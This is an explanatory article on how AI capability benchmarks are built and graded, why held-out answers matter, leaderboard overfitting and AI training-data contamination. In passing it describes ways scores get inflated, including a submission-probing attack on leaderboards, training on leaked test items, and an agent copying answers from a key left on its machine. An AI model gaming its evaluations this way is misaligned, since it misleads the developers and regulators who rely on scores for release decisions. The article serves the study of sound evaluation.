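# How AI capability benchmarks work: hidden answer keys, set tasks and automated grading

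## The parts of a benchmark and the argument it supports

A capability benchmark is an exam for an AI model. It has a fixed set of tasks, an answer key, a rule for grading and a way of combining the marks into a single score. Most models tested today are large language models, which are programs that have learned from enormous quantities of text to write a reply to whatever text they receive. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt describes technology executives reciting their company's score on one benchmark, MMLU, to shareholders. MMLU is a set of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions. Other benchmarks require the model to produce a number, a working computer program or a long piece of writing.

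Companies use benchmark scores to choose products, and developers and governments use them as evidence when judging whether a model is safe to release. They want to know what the model can or cannot do, but a score measures only one set of its answers. Inferring the model's abilities from its score requires an argument whose premises may be false.

### Five items from start to finish

An invented example shows all the parts of a benchmark. Suppose a small firm wants to know whether a model can handle its back-office arithmetic and light programming. An employee writes five *items*, each a single question or task, and an *answer key* that records what counts as correct for each item. The table shows the items and the key, along with one model's answers and the marks given to those answers.

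| | Item | Answer key | Model's answer | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An invoice dated 15 March is payable within 30 days. What is the last day for payment? (A) 13 April (B) 14 April (C) 15 April (D) 16 April | B | B | 1 |
| 2 | A price rises by 10% and then falls by 10%. Compared with the start it is (A) higher (B) the same (C) 1% lower (D) 10% lower | C | C | 1 |
| 3 | A printer prints 12 pages a minute. How many minutes does it need for 240 pages? | 20 | "20 minutes" | 1 |
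| 4 | What is 347 × 286? | 99242 | 99142 | 0 |
| 5 | Write a Python function `second_highest(bids)` that returns the second-highest distinct bid in a list, or `None` if there is none. | `[3, 1, 2]` gives 2; `[5, 5, 4]` gives 4; `[7]` gives `None`; `[8, 2, 6, 1]` gives 6 | `def second_highest(bids): return sorted(bids)[-2]` | 0 |

The key is a letter for each multiple-choice item, a number for each sum, and a set of tests for the programming task, item 5. Each test pairs an input with the output that a correct function returns. Item 5 needs no sample program in its key because many different functions would pass the tests. If the firm had also wanted a business letter, the key for that item would have been a list of criteria.

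Until the test is over, the employee keeps the items and the key on a machine that neither the model nor its developer can access. Material withheld this way is called *held-out*. The tests for item 5 must be kept secret too, just like the letter for item 1, because a programmer who knew the four inputs could write a function that looks up the four outputs instead of computing them.

To run the test, a short script sends the model the text of each item, without the key, and stores the reply. The employee has to set the conditions beforehand. Each item goes into a fresh conversation with an instruction to finish with a final answer, and the model gets one attempt, without a calculator or internet access. These conditions, along with any limits on time and computing budget, make up the *test protocol*.

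The *grader* is a second program. It compares letters directly, picks the number out of a reply to a sum, and runs the submitted function on the four test inputs, giving a mark of 1 only if all four outputs match. The function in the table sorts the bids and returns the last but one, which works on two of the inputs. On `[5, 5, 4]` it returns 5, because it counts the tied top bid twice, and on `[7]` it crashes. So it earns nothing. The *score* is the mean of the marks $m_i$ over the $n$ items:

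$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i = \frac{1+1+1+0+0}{5} = 60\%$$

The employee could have got different scores from the same answers. Exact text matching would have marked "20 minutes" wrong where the key has "20", for a score of 40%. Giving credit for the share of tests passed would have added half a mark for item 5, for a score of 70%. In item 4, the model's product is off by 100 in nearly 100,000 but scores the same as a blank. The entry on AI evaluation in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science works through almost the same task, 1,000 multiplications of three-digit integers, and adds mean error as a second measure alongside accuracy, which would distinguish near misses from large errors.

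Changing the protocol can move the score even further. If the model is allowed to run Python before it answers, it can compute the product exactly, and it may find and fix the crash in its function. The same model could then score 100%.

*Benchy* (Daniel, Ibañez and colleagues, 2026) writes a benchmark as $B = (P, S, D)$, where $D$ is the dataset, $S$ the scoring function and $P$ a program that fixes the form of inputs and outputs. A run is then $R = (B, \mathrm{AI})$, where $\mathrm{AI}$ is the system being tested. A score belongs to a run, so quoting it as a property of the model alone leaves out the benchmark's effect on the result. That effect can be large. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026), a crossed comparison of five benchmarks for harmful behaviour, found that the choice of scoring procedure changed the results more than the choice of prompts did, and that models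 in the middle of the ranking changed places. Harmfulness is harder to judge than a product of two integers, so the effect is probably smaller for items like the first four above.

### Where the method comes from

The method grew out of pattern recognition, the attempt to make machines read characters and identify shapes. Hardt dates it to the late 1950s and reduces it to one trick: split the data in two, let researchers do as they like with the training part, and rank their models on the test part. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) recount in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that Bill Highleyman set out many of the principles in a 1959 thesis on handwritten characters and mailed the dataset to other researchers.

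Public agencies made scoring on withheld data a regular practice. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has evaluated automated fingerprint identification since the late 1960s. In the 1980s, after years of funding AI research whose promises nobody could check, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began to sponsor shared tasks in speech recognition and machine translation. Competitors received common training data, and the organisers, including NIST, scored every system on data they had withheld. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), by Raji, Denton and colleagues, traces the scheme to Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA. Frequent scoring also sped up the work, according to *More than Marketing?* (2024), because researchers no longer had to wait for an occasional evaluation to learn whether a change had helped. Soon after the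 DARPA tasks began, a graduate student, David Aha, put the UCI repository online with datasets already split into training and test parts, according to Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021).

Each of those systems did one task, and its builders trained it for that task on known data. A general language model will attempt nearly any task a user can put into words, and its training data, which outsiders cannot inspect, includes a large part of the internet. Most of its benchmarks consist only of a test set, and it is often impossible to find out whether that test set was in the training data.

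### The official guidance of 2026

Governments have begun to publish guidance on running such tests. On 30 January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation released a first public draft of *NIST AI 800-2*, on automated benchmark evaluations of language models, and took comments until 31 March. The practices are voluntary, and the accompanying notice, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, names the technical staff who carry out evaluations as the main audience. The draft covers defining an objective and selecting benchmarks, then implementing and running the test, and finally analysing and reporting the results. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) summarises the draft's view that automated benchmarks work best on structured, verifiable tasks that stay stable over time, and less well on tasks that involve subjective judgement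 or human participation. Evaluators should report the uncertainty of a score and keep their claims within what the benchmark covers.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) welcomes the draft's structure but argues that it is too narrow, because accuracy hides how a system fails. The Princeton researchers had tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, five runs to a task, and found that the same system frequently produced different outcomes on the same task under the same conditions. The firm's 60% could come from a model that always fails items 4 and 5, which the firm could avoid using for multiplication and programming, or just as well from a model that fails a different pair each time, which would rule out that precaution.

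The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published the second document, *Best Practice*, in July 2026. The Network, formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. *Best Practice* is its first guidance document, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It builds on the NIST draft and addresses third-party evaluators, who test models that they did not make. It goes further than the NIST draft on *elicitation*, the effort an evaluator makes to get a model's best performance. It recommends that evaluators who adjust prompts and settings do so on one set of items and report the score on another that they have not looked at while tuning, so that items are held out from the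 evaluator as well as from the model. The Network counts the failure to do this among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

The guidance assumes that the evaluator picks an existing benchmark, and it doesn't cover building one or interpreting the results. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), a summary page from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, also states these limits. A third-party evaluator who follows the guidance exactly will have a well-documented score but no explanation of what it means.

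### Tests that are easy to confuse with capability benchmarks

The Network also sets aside several other ways of testing a model. All of them apply to breaking into computers, so that skill is a useful example. A capability benchmark might give the model a practice server with a secret string hidden on it and an instruction to find the string. The grader compares the model's answer with the key, and the result is evidence of whether the model can break in.

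A *propensity* evaluation measures how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. For example, the tester might ask the model only to tidy some files, and watch whether it breaks into a neighbouring machine when a password blocks it. In *red-teaming*, testers attack the safeguards, using disguised requests and trick prompts to get help that the developer has trained the model to refuse.

Preference votes need no answer key. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) cites Chatbot Arena as an example of pairwise comparison. People there look at two answers and choose the one they like better. An explanation of a break-in technique could win such a vote because it is clear and friendly, even if it is wrong.

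In a *human uplift study*, some people attempt a task with the model's help, others attempt it with, say, an internet search, and the researchers measure the difference. Carro and colleagues exclude such studies from their definition of capability evaluation because these studies treat the AI's assistance as an intervention whose effect has to be measured. NIST also covers uplift in a separate document, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), whose comment period opened on 24 November; "SI" stands for super intelligence.

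A model's results on these tests can diverge. A model at the top of a break-in benchmark may refuse every such request from the public, and one with a modest score may still be a great help to a beginner. Active safeguards can also lower a model's score on a capability test, because a refusal scores zero, just as a failed attempt does. The Network therefore wants evaluators to record whether safeguards were on and to justify the choice.

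### From a score to a decision

What would entitle the firm to conclude, from 60%, that the model can or cannot do its office work? Freiesleben and Zezulka give the general form of the answer, which they take from the theory of psychological and educational testing:

$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

$M(F)$ is the measurement, the scores of a set of models $F$. $I$ is the inference that someone wants to draw, and $A$ is the additional assumptions that make the inference valid. Even the most modest inference, from the score to performance on new items of the same kind, assumes that the test data are independent of the model, that the items are independent draws from one population, and that there are enough of them. A claim about a capability also requires further assumptions. For a decision about releasing a language model, the argument runs as follows.

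1. The model had not seen the answers.
2. The key is correct.
3. The grader applies the key correctly.
4. The score is precise enough for the use that people make of it.
5. The tasks stand for the capability, and the model did its best on them.

Therefore the model has the capability, or lacks it, and a decision about release may rest on that.

Each premise can fail in the five-item benchmark. If the employee copied the items from a website, the model may have recalled "B" and "20" from its training data instead of working them out. If the employee treats March as a thirty-day month, they will enter C in the key for item 1, and a model that answers correctly will lose a mark. The grader that rejects "20 minutes" misapplies a correct key. Carro and colleagues distinguish these last two faults by giving the roles different names. An annotator labels the test data before the test, and an evaluator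 judges the outputs afterwards. The two faults also need different fixes, since rewriting the grader doesn't correct a wrong key.

The score is imprecise because changing the mark on one of the five questions moves it by 20 percentage points. In a companion document on statistics, NIST distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy across the larger population of similar questions. The firm has measured the model's accuracy on five questions, but it wants to know how accurate the model will be on the thousands of similar questions that will come up in the office.

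The fifth premise combines two conditions. The tasks must represent the work, a requirement called *construct validity*, but nothing in the table tests whether the model can read a crumpled receipt. The model must also have had a fair chance to show what it can do. The protocol took away its calculator, so it may not have had that chance.

How much a given failure matters depends on whether the benchmark is used to show that a model *can* do something or that it *cannot*. Leaked answers and a lenient grader raise the score, so they weaken the claim that the model can. They do little harm to the claim that it cannot, because a model that fails even after seeing the answers is unlikely to succeed without them. An over-strict grader, a refusal, a clumsy prompt or a missing tool weakens that second claim by lowering the score. A wrong answer key usually lowers the score too, though it can raise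 it if the model gives the same wrong answer.

The firm would be relying on the positive claim if it put the model to work. A developer who says that a model is safe to release because it cannot help anyone break into a power station is relying on the negative claim. That claim depends mainly on the fifth premise, especially on whether the testers tried hard enough. The developer must also judge how much of a dangerous capability is too much, which is not something an answer key contains.

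## Why the answers must be held out

Suppose the second system entered in the firm's five-item benchmark is a short program that looks up each item in a stored answer key. It answers the first four items with B, C, 20 and 99242, and item 5 with a function that looks up the four expected outputs. It scores 100%, while the language model scores 60%. But when asked for 348 × 286, which is not in the key, the program returns nothing.

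A system with no ability at all could get a perfect score on items it has already seen, simply by looking up stored answers, and better tasks or stricter grading wouldn't change that. The first premise of the argument, that the model had not seen the answers, rules out such a lookup table. When the premise holds, it's also possible to work out how much evidence of ability a score provides.

### What a score on unseen items guarantees

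Let $p$ be the model's true accuracy, meaning the share it would get right of the whole population of items from which the benchmark comes, and let $s$ be its score on $n$ of them. Assume that the $n$ items are independent random draws from that population, and that the developer fixed the model without any information about them. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, then limits the chance that the score misses the true accuracy by more than $e$:

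$$P(|s - p| > e) \le 2\exp(-2ne^2)$$

To get the margin at 95% confidence, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for $e$. With 1,000 items,

$$e = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2 \times 1000}} \approx 0.043$$

or 4.3 percentage points. With the firm's five items the same formula gives 61 points, so a score of 60% excludes nothing.

The formula does not depend on the model's size or design. The model may have three parameters or a trillion, and its builders may have trained it on anything except the test items. A limit can also be derived without held-out data, from the model's complexity and its errors in training. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, call such limits much too loose to be of practical value, and increasingly so as models grow.

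With many models, some will be lucky. The chance that at least one of $k$ models misses by more than $e$ is at most the sum of their separate chances, which gives the version that Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, take as their starting point:

$$P(\text{any of } k \text{ scores misses by more than } e) \le 2k\exp(-2ne^2)$$

For 1,000 models and 1,000 items, the margin that covers all the models at once is about 7.3 points. For a million models with the same number of items, it is 9.4 points. The margin grows this slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of models, $k$, so one test set could be used to test a very large number of models, provided their developers had fixed all of them in advance.

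### What feedback does to the guarantee

Developers submit a model, look at the score, change something and submit again. The first score depends on the test items, and the developers use it to decide what to change, so the second model also depends on the items, even though the developers haven't seen any answers.

When each score can influence the next model, $k$ in the formula must include every model the developer *might* have submitted. A score on 1,000 items can take 1,001 values, and each value might prompt a different next step. After ten scores there are about $10^{30}$ possible histories, each leading to its own model, and the formula gives a margin of 19 points. That is far wider than the margin for a thousand models fixed in advance.

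This shows only that the guarantee has weakened, since real scores may stay well within a limit of 19 points. But Blum and Hardt describe a way to raise a score deliberately without any ability. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes/no items.

1. Submit 400 lists of answers, each made by tossing a coin for every item.
2. Keep the lists that scored above 50%, which will be about half of them.
3. Build a final list by taking, for each item, the majority answer among the lists kept.

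A random list scores 50% on average, with a typical deviation of about 1.6 points, so the lists kept in step 2 average about 51.3%. Each is therefore a very weak hint about every answer, but a majority vote over 200 of them is a stronger one, and the final list's expected score is about 64%. With 100 lists instead of 400, the expected score is about 57%. The gain grows like $\sqrt{k/n}$, so four times as many submissions double it. The formula for 400 models fixed in advance would have given a margin of only 7 points. On new items the same procedure still gets 50%, because the votes contain no information about them.

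Blum and Hardt simulated this attack on a contest with 12,000 hidden labels, of which 4,000 determined the public leaderboard. The public score kept improving with more submissions, while performance on the other 8,000 labels stayed at chance. Rounding the published scores to five decimal places, as the contest platform Kaggle did, did not prevent the attack. It works as long as the scores are accurate to about $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of labels used for the public score. For 4,000 labels, that is 1.6 percentage points.

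Few people would do this deliberately, but an analyst can get a similar result by accident. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin toss. Their simulated analyst found attributes that correlated with the label in the training data, kept those whose correlation had the same sign in the held-out data, and combined the 500 strongest by majority vote. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the held-out examples, although no classifier could truly do better than 50% on random labels. The score was inflated because the analyst graded the classifier on the same held-out data used to choose its attributes. This mistake is easy to make because checking a correlation on separate data looks like good practice.

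### Ways to reuse a test set

The simplest remedy is to hold out two sets. Developers use the first, the *validation set*, as often as they like, and the organiser uses the final test set once. Kaggle, where companies and teachers post prediction contests, does something similar. Contestants submit predictions for all the test examples without knowing which ones count towards the public leaderboard. When the contest closes, the private scores on the remaining examples decide the winner. The Network's advice on tuning prompts applies the same split to evaluators. Splitting uses up items, though, and a final set that people keep using after the first grading becomes a validation set.

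Organisers can also limit the number of submissions. With ten random lists instead of 400, the guessing attack on 1,000 items gains only about two points. Kaggle restricts how often a team may submit, but a per-team limit fails if one team opens several accounts.

Dwork and colleagues proposed a *reusable holdout*, which limits how much each answer reveals. A developer submits a model to an algorithm called Thresholdout, which compares the model's accuracy on the training data with its accuracy on the held-out data. If the two are close, the algorithm returns the training figure, which the developer already knew, so the developer learns only that they are close. If they are far apart, it returns the held-out figure with some random noise added and deducts one from a budget. The algorithm stops answering when the budget runs out.

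Confirmations use up almost none of the budget under this scheme, so the number of questions can be exponential in $n$. Detecting overfitting does use up the budget, which can grow roughly as the square of the number of held-out items. The proof relies on differential privacy, a mathematical standard that limits how much any single example can influence the output. In the coin-toss experiment, Thresholdout treated figures within four points of each other as close, and it prevented the false 63% result. When the researchers planted 20 attributes with a real relation to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier. However, most language-model benchmarks have no training part, so Thresholdout would have nothing to compare the held-out score with.

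Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, needs only the test set. It publishes a new score only when a submission beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. If the margin is one percentage point, the published score can change only about 100 times, however many submissions there are. The number of possible sequences of published scores therefore grows far more slowly with each submission than if the leaderboard published every exact score. This limits the error of the best score on the board to at most the order of $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, where $k$ is the number of submissions and $n$ is the number of test examples. The bound thus grows with the logarithm of $k$ rather than its square root. In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) improved the dependence on $n$ from $n^{-1/3}$ to $n^{-0.4}$ by adding randomness.

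Blum and Hardt reran 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality through a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin. Only a few places among the top ten changed, and the differences were too small to be statistically significant. The contest had shown little overfitting, so the rerun was a better test of whether a stricter leaderboard disrupts honest contests than of whether it prevents overfitting.

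### The record on ImageNet and Kaggle

By this theory, the image-recognition research of the 2010s should have gone badly wrong. For almost a decade, researchers tuned their models on the public test images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, from dog breeds to household objects. They used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, just as much.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 to check whether models did as well on new images. They used the original sources, which for ImageNet meant photographs uploaded to Flickr in the same period as the originals, and followed the original labelling instructions. For ImageNet, they again paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to select images that matched each class. They then ran models from a decade of research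 on 10,000 new images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

Every model did worse. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model went from 83% to 72%, a loss the researchers equate with about five years of progress. But the order of the models hardly changed, and a straight line fitted the ImageNet results closely:

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2\%$$

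If years of tuning had fitted the models to the original test images, later models would have improved on them but stagnated on the new set, and the slope would have been below 1. It was above 1 on ImageNet and about 1.7 on CIFAR-10, so later models lost less accuracy on the new set than earlier ones did.

Recht and colleagues attribute most of the drop to slightly harder images. To see how much the choice of images could matter, they built three versions of the new ImageNet set from the same pool of photographs, all with correct labels. Models scored 2 points higher than on the original on the version made from the images workers selected most often. They scored 12 points lower on the version whose selection rates most closely matched the original's. A seemingly minor choice in assembling a test can therefore move scores by 14 points. The explanation is still partial, because the researchers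 could not say why the matched version was harder than the original despite similar selection rates.

They also left open the possibility that reuse had inflated every model's score by the same amount, which would not have changed the slope. Testing for that requires a second test set drawn at random from the same pool as the first. Kaggle's contests have two such sets, one for public scores and one for private scores. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two scores in 120 contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Contestants saw only their public scores during a contest, so a public score much better than the private one would be a sign of overfitting.

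In the 34 contests that Kaggle scored by plain accuracy, the average gap between public and private scores was mostly within two points and was negative as often as positive. Of the five contests with larger gaps, one had not split its data at random, one took all its data from seven people, and three had public or private sets of between 90 and 209 examples. The researchers found some signs of overfitting among the top tenth of submissions, where it should be worst. In a contest to predict insurance purchases, which drew 24,532 submissions, the best public scores overstated the private ones by about one point. The gaps in many contests were also larger than chance would produce, but with hundreds of thousands of test examples even a tiny gap is statistically significant. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set that many people will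 reuse, and MMLU meets that minimum.

Miller (2022), in *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found the same for language. He rebuilt the test set of SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia passages, and saw no overfitting of this kind, even though the benchmark had been heavily reused for more than five years.

### Why rankings held up better than scores

Part of the explanation is that a harder test lowers every score together. Recht and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. Each image has a difficulty, and difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Each classifier $j$ has a single skill $s_j$. Its accuracy is then

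$$\alpha_j = \Phi\left(\frac{s_j - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, a curve that rises from 0 to 1. Harder images raise $\mu$ and every accuracy falls. The order stays the same because the classifiers differ only in $s_j$. The researchers offer this as an illustration rather than the true mechanism, and it depends on one number being enough to describe a classifier's skill.

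That doesn't explain why reuse did so little damage. Miller points out that the models on these leaderboards make very similar predictions, and proves that this similarity protects against overfitting. If two models are both right or both wrong on 950 of 1,000 items, the choice of items can affect the gap between their scores only through the other 50. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who act only on clear improvements are in effect applying the Ladder themselves. Recht and colleagues add that everyone trained similar models on the same fixed training set, so the models anyone could have submitted were a small fraction of all possible models. They found little evidence favoring any one explanation over the others.

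Rankings are also stable only if the models' scores are far enough apart. On the new ImageNet images, the first-placed model fell to third and the fourth rose to first, but their scores were almost equal. Roelofs and colleagues left rank changes out of their Kaggle study because chance alone can reorder models with nearly identical scores.

Hardt's book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) is about why benchmarks worked at all. In an essay of the same name, he observes that under the rules of statistics researchers should have locked the test sets in a vault, but they put them on the internet. He concludes that benchmarks' main scientific product is rankings, and that accuracies transfer poorly even between similar datasets. His most striking example is ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images designed to resemble ImageNet only in size. When researchers trained the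 main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

This offers little reassurance for a decision about release. The ranking is enough for choosing between two models, but judging whether a model is good enough at a task, or too good at a dangerous one, requires the score itself, which shifted by 11 points when the test images changed.

### What language models changed

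All of this evidence comes from systems that learned one task from a known training set. Language model developers choose their own training data, so the protection of a shared training set is gone. Hardt writes in the essay that a worse model may score higher because it prepared better for the test. He proposes giving every model the same extra training on the task before comparing them.

Sculley and colleagues, who work at Kaggle, write that the findings on reuse deeply surprised them, and they now think leaked test data is a greater danger than reuse. Every major language model they had tried had memorised the contents of standard Kaggle test sets in detail. The researchers recommend fresh contests as the best form of evaluation. Kaggle runs contests and could benefit from this recommendation, but that doesn't change what the models had memorised.

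Language-model rankings also often combine many tasks, which makes a single number a much less plausible description of a model's skill. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular multi-task benchmarks can change the order of the strongest ones. The past stability of the ImageNet rankings is therefore not a good reason to assume that a new language-model leaderboard will be stable.

### The best of 27 variants

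Selecting models by score has also caused a public dispute over Chatbot Arena, the preference-voting site now called LMArena. The site has no answer key to hide, but its ratings come from a finite sample of votes, so choosing the highest-rated of several variants inflates the rating in the same way. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the platform let some companies test several unreleased variants of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models, and Google had 10 between January and March 2025. The researchers saw none from academic laboratories.

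If each variant's measured rating $\hat\beta_k$ is its true rating plus some luck, the best of $N$ measured ratings is on average higher than a typical one:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(\hat\beta_1, \dots, \hat\beta_N)] > \mathbb{E}[\hat\beta_k]$$

Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The paper's simulation is less helpful for judging the size of the effect because the reported gains are inconsistent, at about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.

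LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary statistical noise. It also denied favouritism, saying that any provider may submit as many variants as it likes while there is capacity, and that large laboratories submit more because they develop more. In a statement reported by The Decoder, LMArena added that if private testing helps companies fit their models to people's preferences, "that's a positive thing".

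LMArena is right that a 17-point gap between two copies is noise, but a company that publishes the best of many results tends to pick one that noise has raised. The two copies' ratings had margins of roughly 20 points either way, or a typical deviation of about 10. If 27 identical copies were rated with that precision, the highest rating would on average be about 20 points above the true one. How much this effect raised Llama 4's rating is unknown, because Singh and colleagues had no access to the private ratings. Some of the gain from choosing among variants is also genuine, since real variants differ, unlike identical copies, and voters may prefer the winner.

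Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained to the organisers that its model appeared in too few votes. They want the platform to publish every result, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants can be tested at once, for example to three. The platform could also correct for luck by using a final test set. If it discarded the votes that had picked the winning variant and rated that variant again on new ones, the lucky part of its lead would disappear and any real advantage would remain.

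## How answers leak and how they are kept secret

A fresh test set restores the statistical guarantee only if its answers are new to the model. Answers can leak to a language model in far more ways than to a Kaggle contestant, so an evaluator has to keep them out of the training data, away from the developer's staff, and inaccessible to the model during the test.

Each kind of secrecy can fail while the others hold. If the firm posts its five items on its website, next year's models may learn them along with the rest of the web. The firm could instead keep the items offline and send them to the model through the developer's API, the connection over which outside programs send text to a model and receive its replies. The developer's servers would then receive a copy of every question. The firm might also test an *agent*, a model that works through many steps with tools such as a browser or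 a command line. If the firm leaves the key on the machine where the agent is working, the agent may copy the answers from it, even though it never saw them in training.

### Routes into the training data

*Contamination* is the presence of benchmark items or answers, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Most of it can happen without bad intent, because benchmark builders publish their items for others to use and developers collect training text from the web. People also discuss items in papers, tutorials and forum threads, often with worked solutions. Developers can filter out exact copies, but *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) notes, citing earlier work, that a paraphrase or translation gets past a filter that looks for matching strings.

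Benchmark questions can also leak during testing, because every API call sends the full text of an item to a company that may log it and later train on its logs. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, compare this with the SAT, the American college admission exam, where students forget most of the questions soon after the test. Evaluators usually rely on contracts and on promises not to keep logs. According to Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, these arrangements have long kept test prompts confidential, but they can't rule out an accidental leak. The query doesn't include the answer, but a developer who has the question can pay an expert to answer it.

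A developer can also raise a score without any leak, by training the model on similar tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls this "benchmaxxing" and uses "benchleaking" for training on the test items themselves. In the firm's benchmark, practising thousands of multiplications will help a model with both 347 × 286 and 348 × 286, while memorising the answer 99242 will help it only with the first.

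Practice can still make scores misleading if the resulting skill is narrow. MaxxBench, a set of 89 programming tasks, tests for this by changing the requirements or starting code of tasks from an existing benchmark. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a replication in which DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the changed ones, while Kimi-K3.1-Pro solved 83.8% and 68.0%. Narrow practice would explain these drops, but so would memorised solutions, and the changed tasks may also be a little harder, as the new ImageNet photographs were.

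### What a leak does to the score

Let $c$ be the share of items that leaked and $p$ the model's true accuracy. If the model recalls every leaked answer and the leaked items are no harder or easier than the rest, then

$$\text{score} = c + (1-c)\,p$$

If 20% of the items have leaked and a model with a true accuracy of 60% answers all of those correctly, it scores $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.6 = 68\%$. This puts it above an uncontaminated model with a true accuracy of 65%.

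The gain is $c(1-p)$, so it shrinks as the model improves. The same leak adds only one point to the score of a model that would have got 95% anyway. On an easy benchmark, a strong model's score may barely rise even if the model has seen every item.

Models don't recall everything they have seen. If $c$ is the share of items that leaked, and $q$ and $p$ are the chances of a correct answer on leaked and unleaked items, the expected score is $cq + (1-c)p$. An audit of the training data can at best determine $c$. Researchers have to measure $q$ by experiment, and it varies enormously.

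### How large the effect is in practice

GSM8K, a public benchmark of grade-school word problems, went online in 2021. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations, commissioned a matching set of new problems called GSM1k as an early check for leaked answers. Some families of models did worse on the new problems, a sign that they had partly memorised the old ones or been fitted to them. The strongest models did about as well on both sets, so even if they had trained on GSM8K, they could also solve new problems of the same kind.

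That comparison couldn't show how often a model had seen a problem. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) controlled this by training models from scratch. They added between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems, to otherwise clean text. The models were tiny by current standards, with 34 to 344 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They solved almost nothing with up to about ten copies, but their scores jumped close to the maximum at around 100.

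The MATH test set contains about 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), so 100 copies made up about 2% of the largest model's training data, which is a high level of contamination. Fresh training text weakened the effect of contamination, as did a small change in the test protocol. When the researchers raised the temperature, a setting that makes the model's choice of words more random, from 0 to 1, the scores of heavily contaminated models fell by a factor of up to 40, compared with about two for lightly contaminated ones. One wrong word can stop a model from reproducing a memorised solution, and this is more likely to happen in a long solution.

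A much smaller leak was visible in the models' *loss*, which measures how improbable a model finds a given text. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the loss on the test set with the curve

$$L(C,R) = E(R) + C_0(R)\,C^{-\alpha(R)}$$

where $C$ is the computing used in training and $R$ the number of copies. $E(R)$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing. For clean data it was 3.594, and with 316 copies it fell to 0.035. A single copy was enough to bring almost every model below 3.594, which no amount of clean training could have achieved if the fitted curve holds. So one copy left a clear trace in the model long before it helped the model answer anything.

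The gains disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers. They conclude that the models had memorised text without learning any mathematics from it. But their uncontaminated models scored almost zero on MATH, so the experiment can't show whether a larger model that could already do some of the problems would learn from seeing the solutions.

Singh found that the benefit can survive rewording. Each LeakScale item is a database query or a short Python program with one value missing. The model sees four candidates and an identifying code. The correct candidate is recorded in a private register and can't be worked out from the task, so a model that has not seen the register should score 25%. Singh then gave two copies of a model extra training, each on the register entries for a different half of the items. Every item was therefore scored on one copy that had seen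 its answer and one that had not, so differences in difficulty between items can't explain a gap in scores.

| Model and type of task | Answer not seen | Answer seen | Gain (points) | Gain when reworded | Gain when restructured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, database queries | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.2 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, database queries | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
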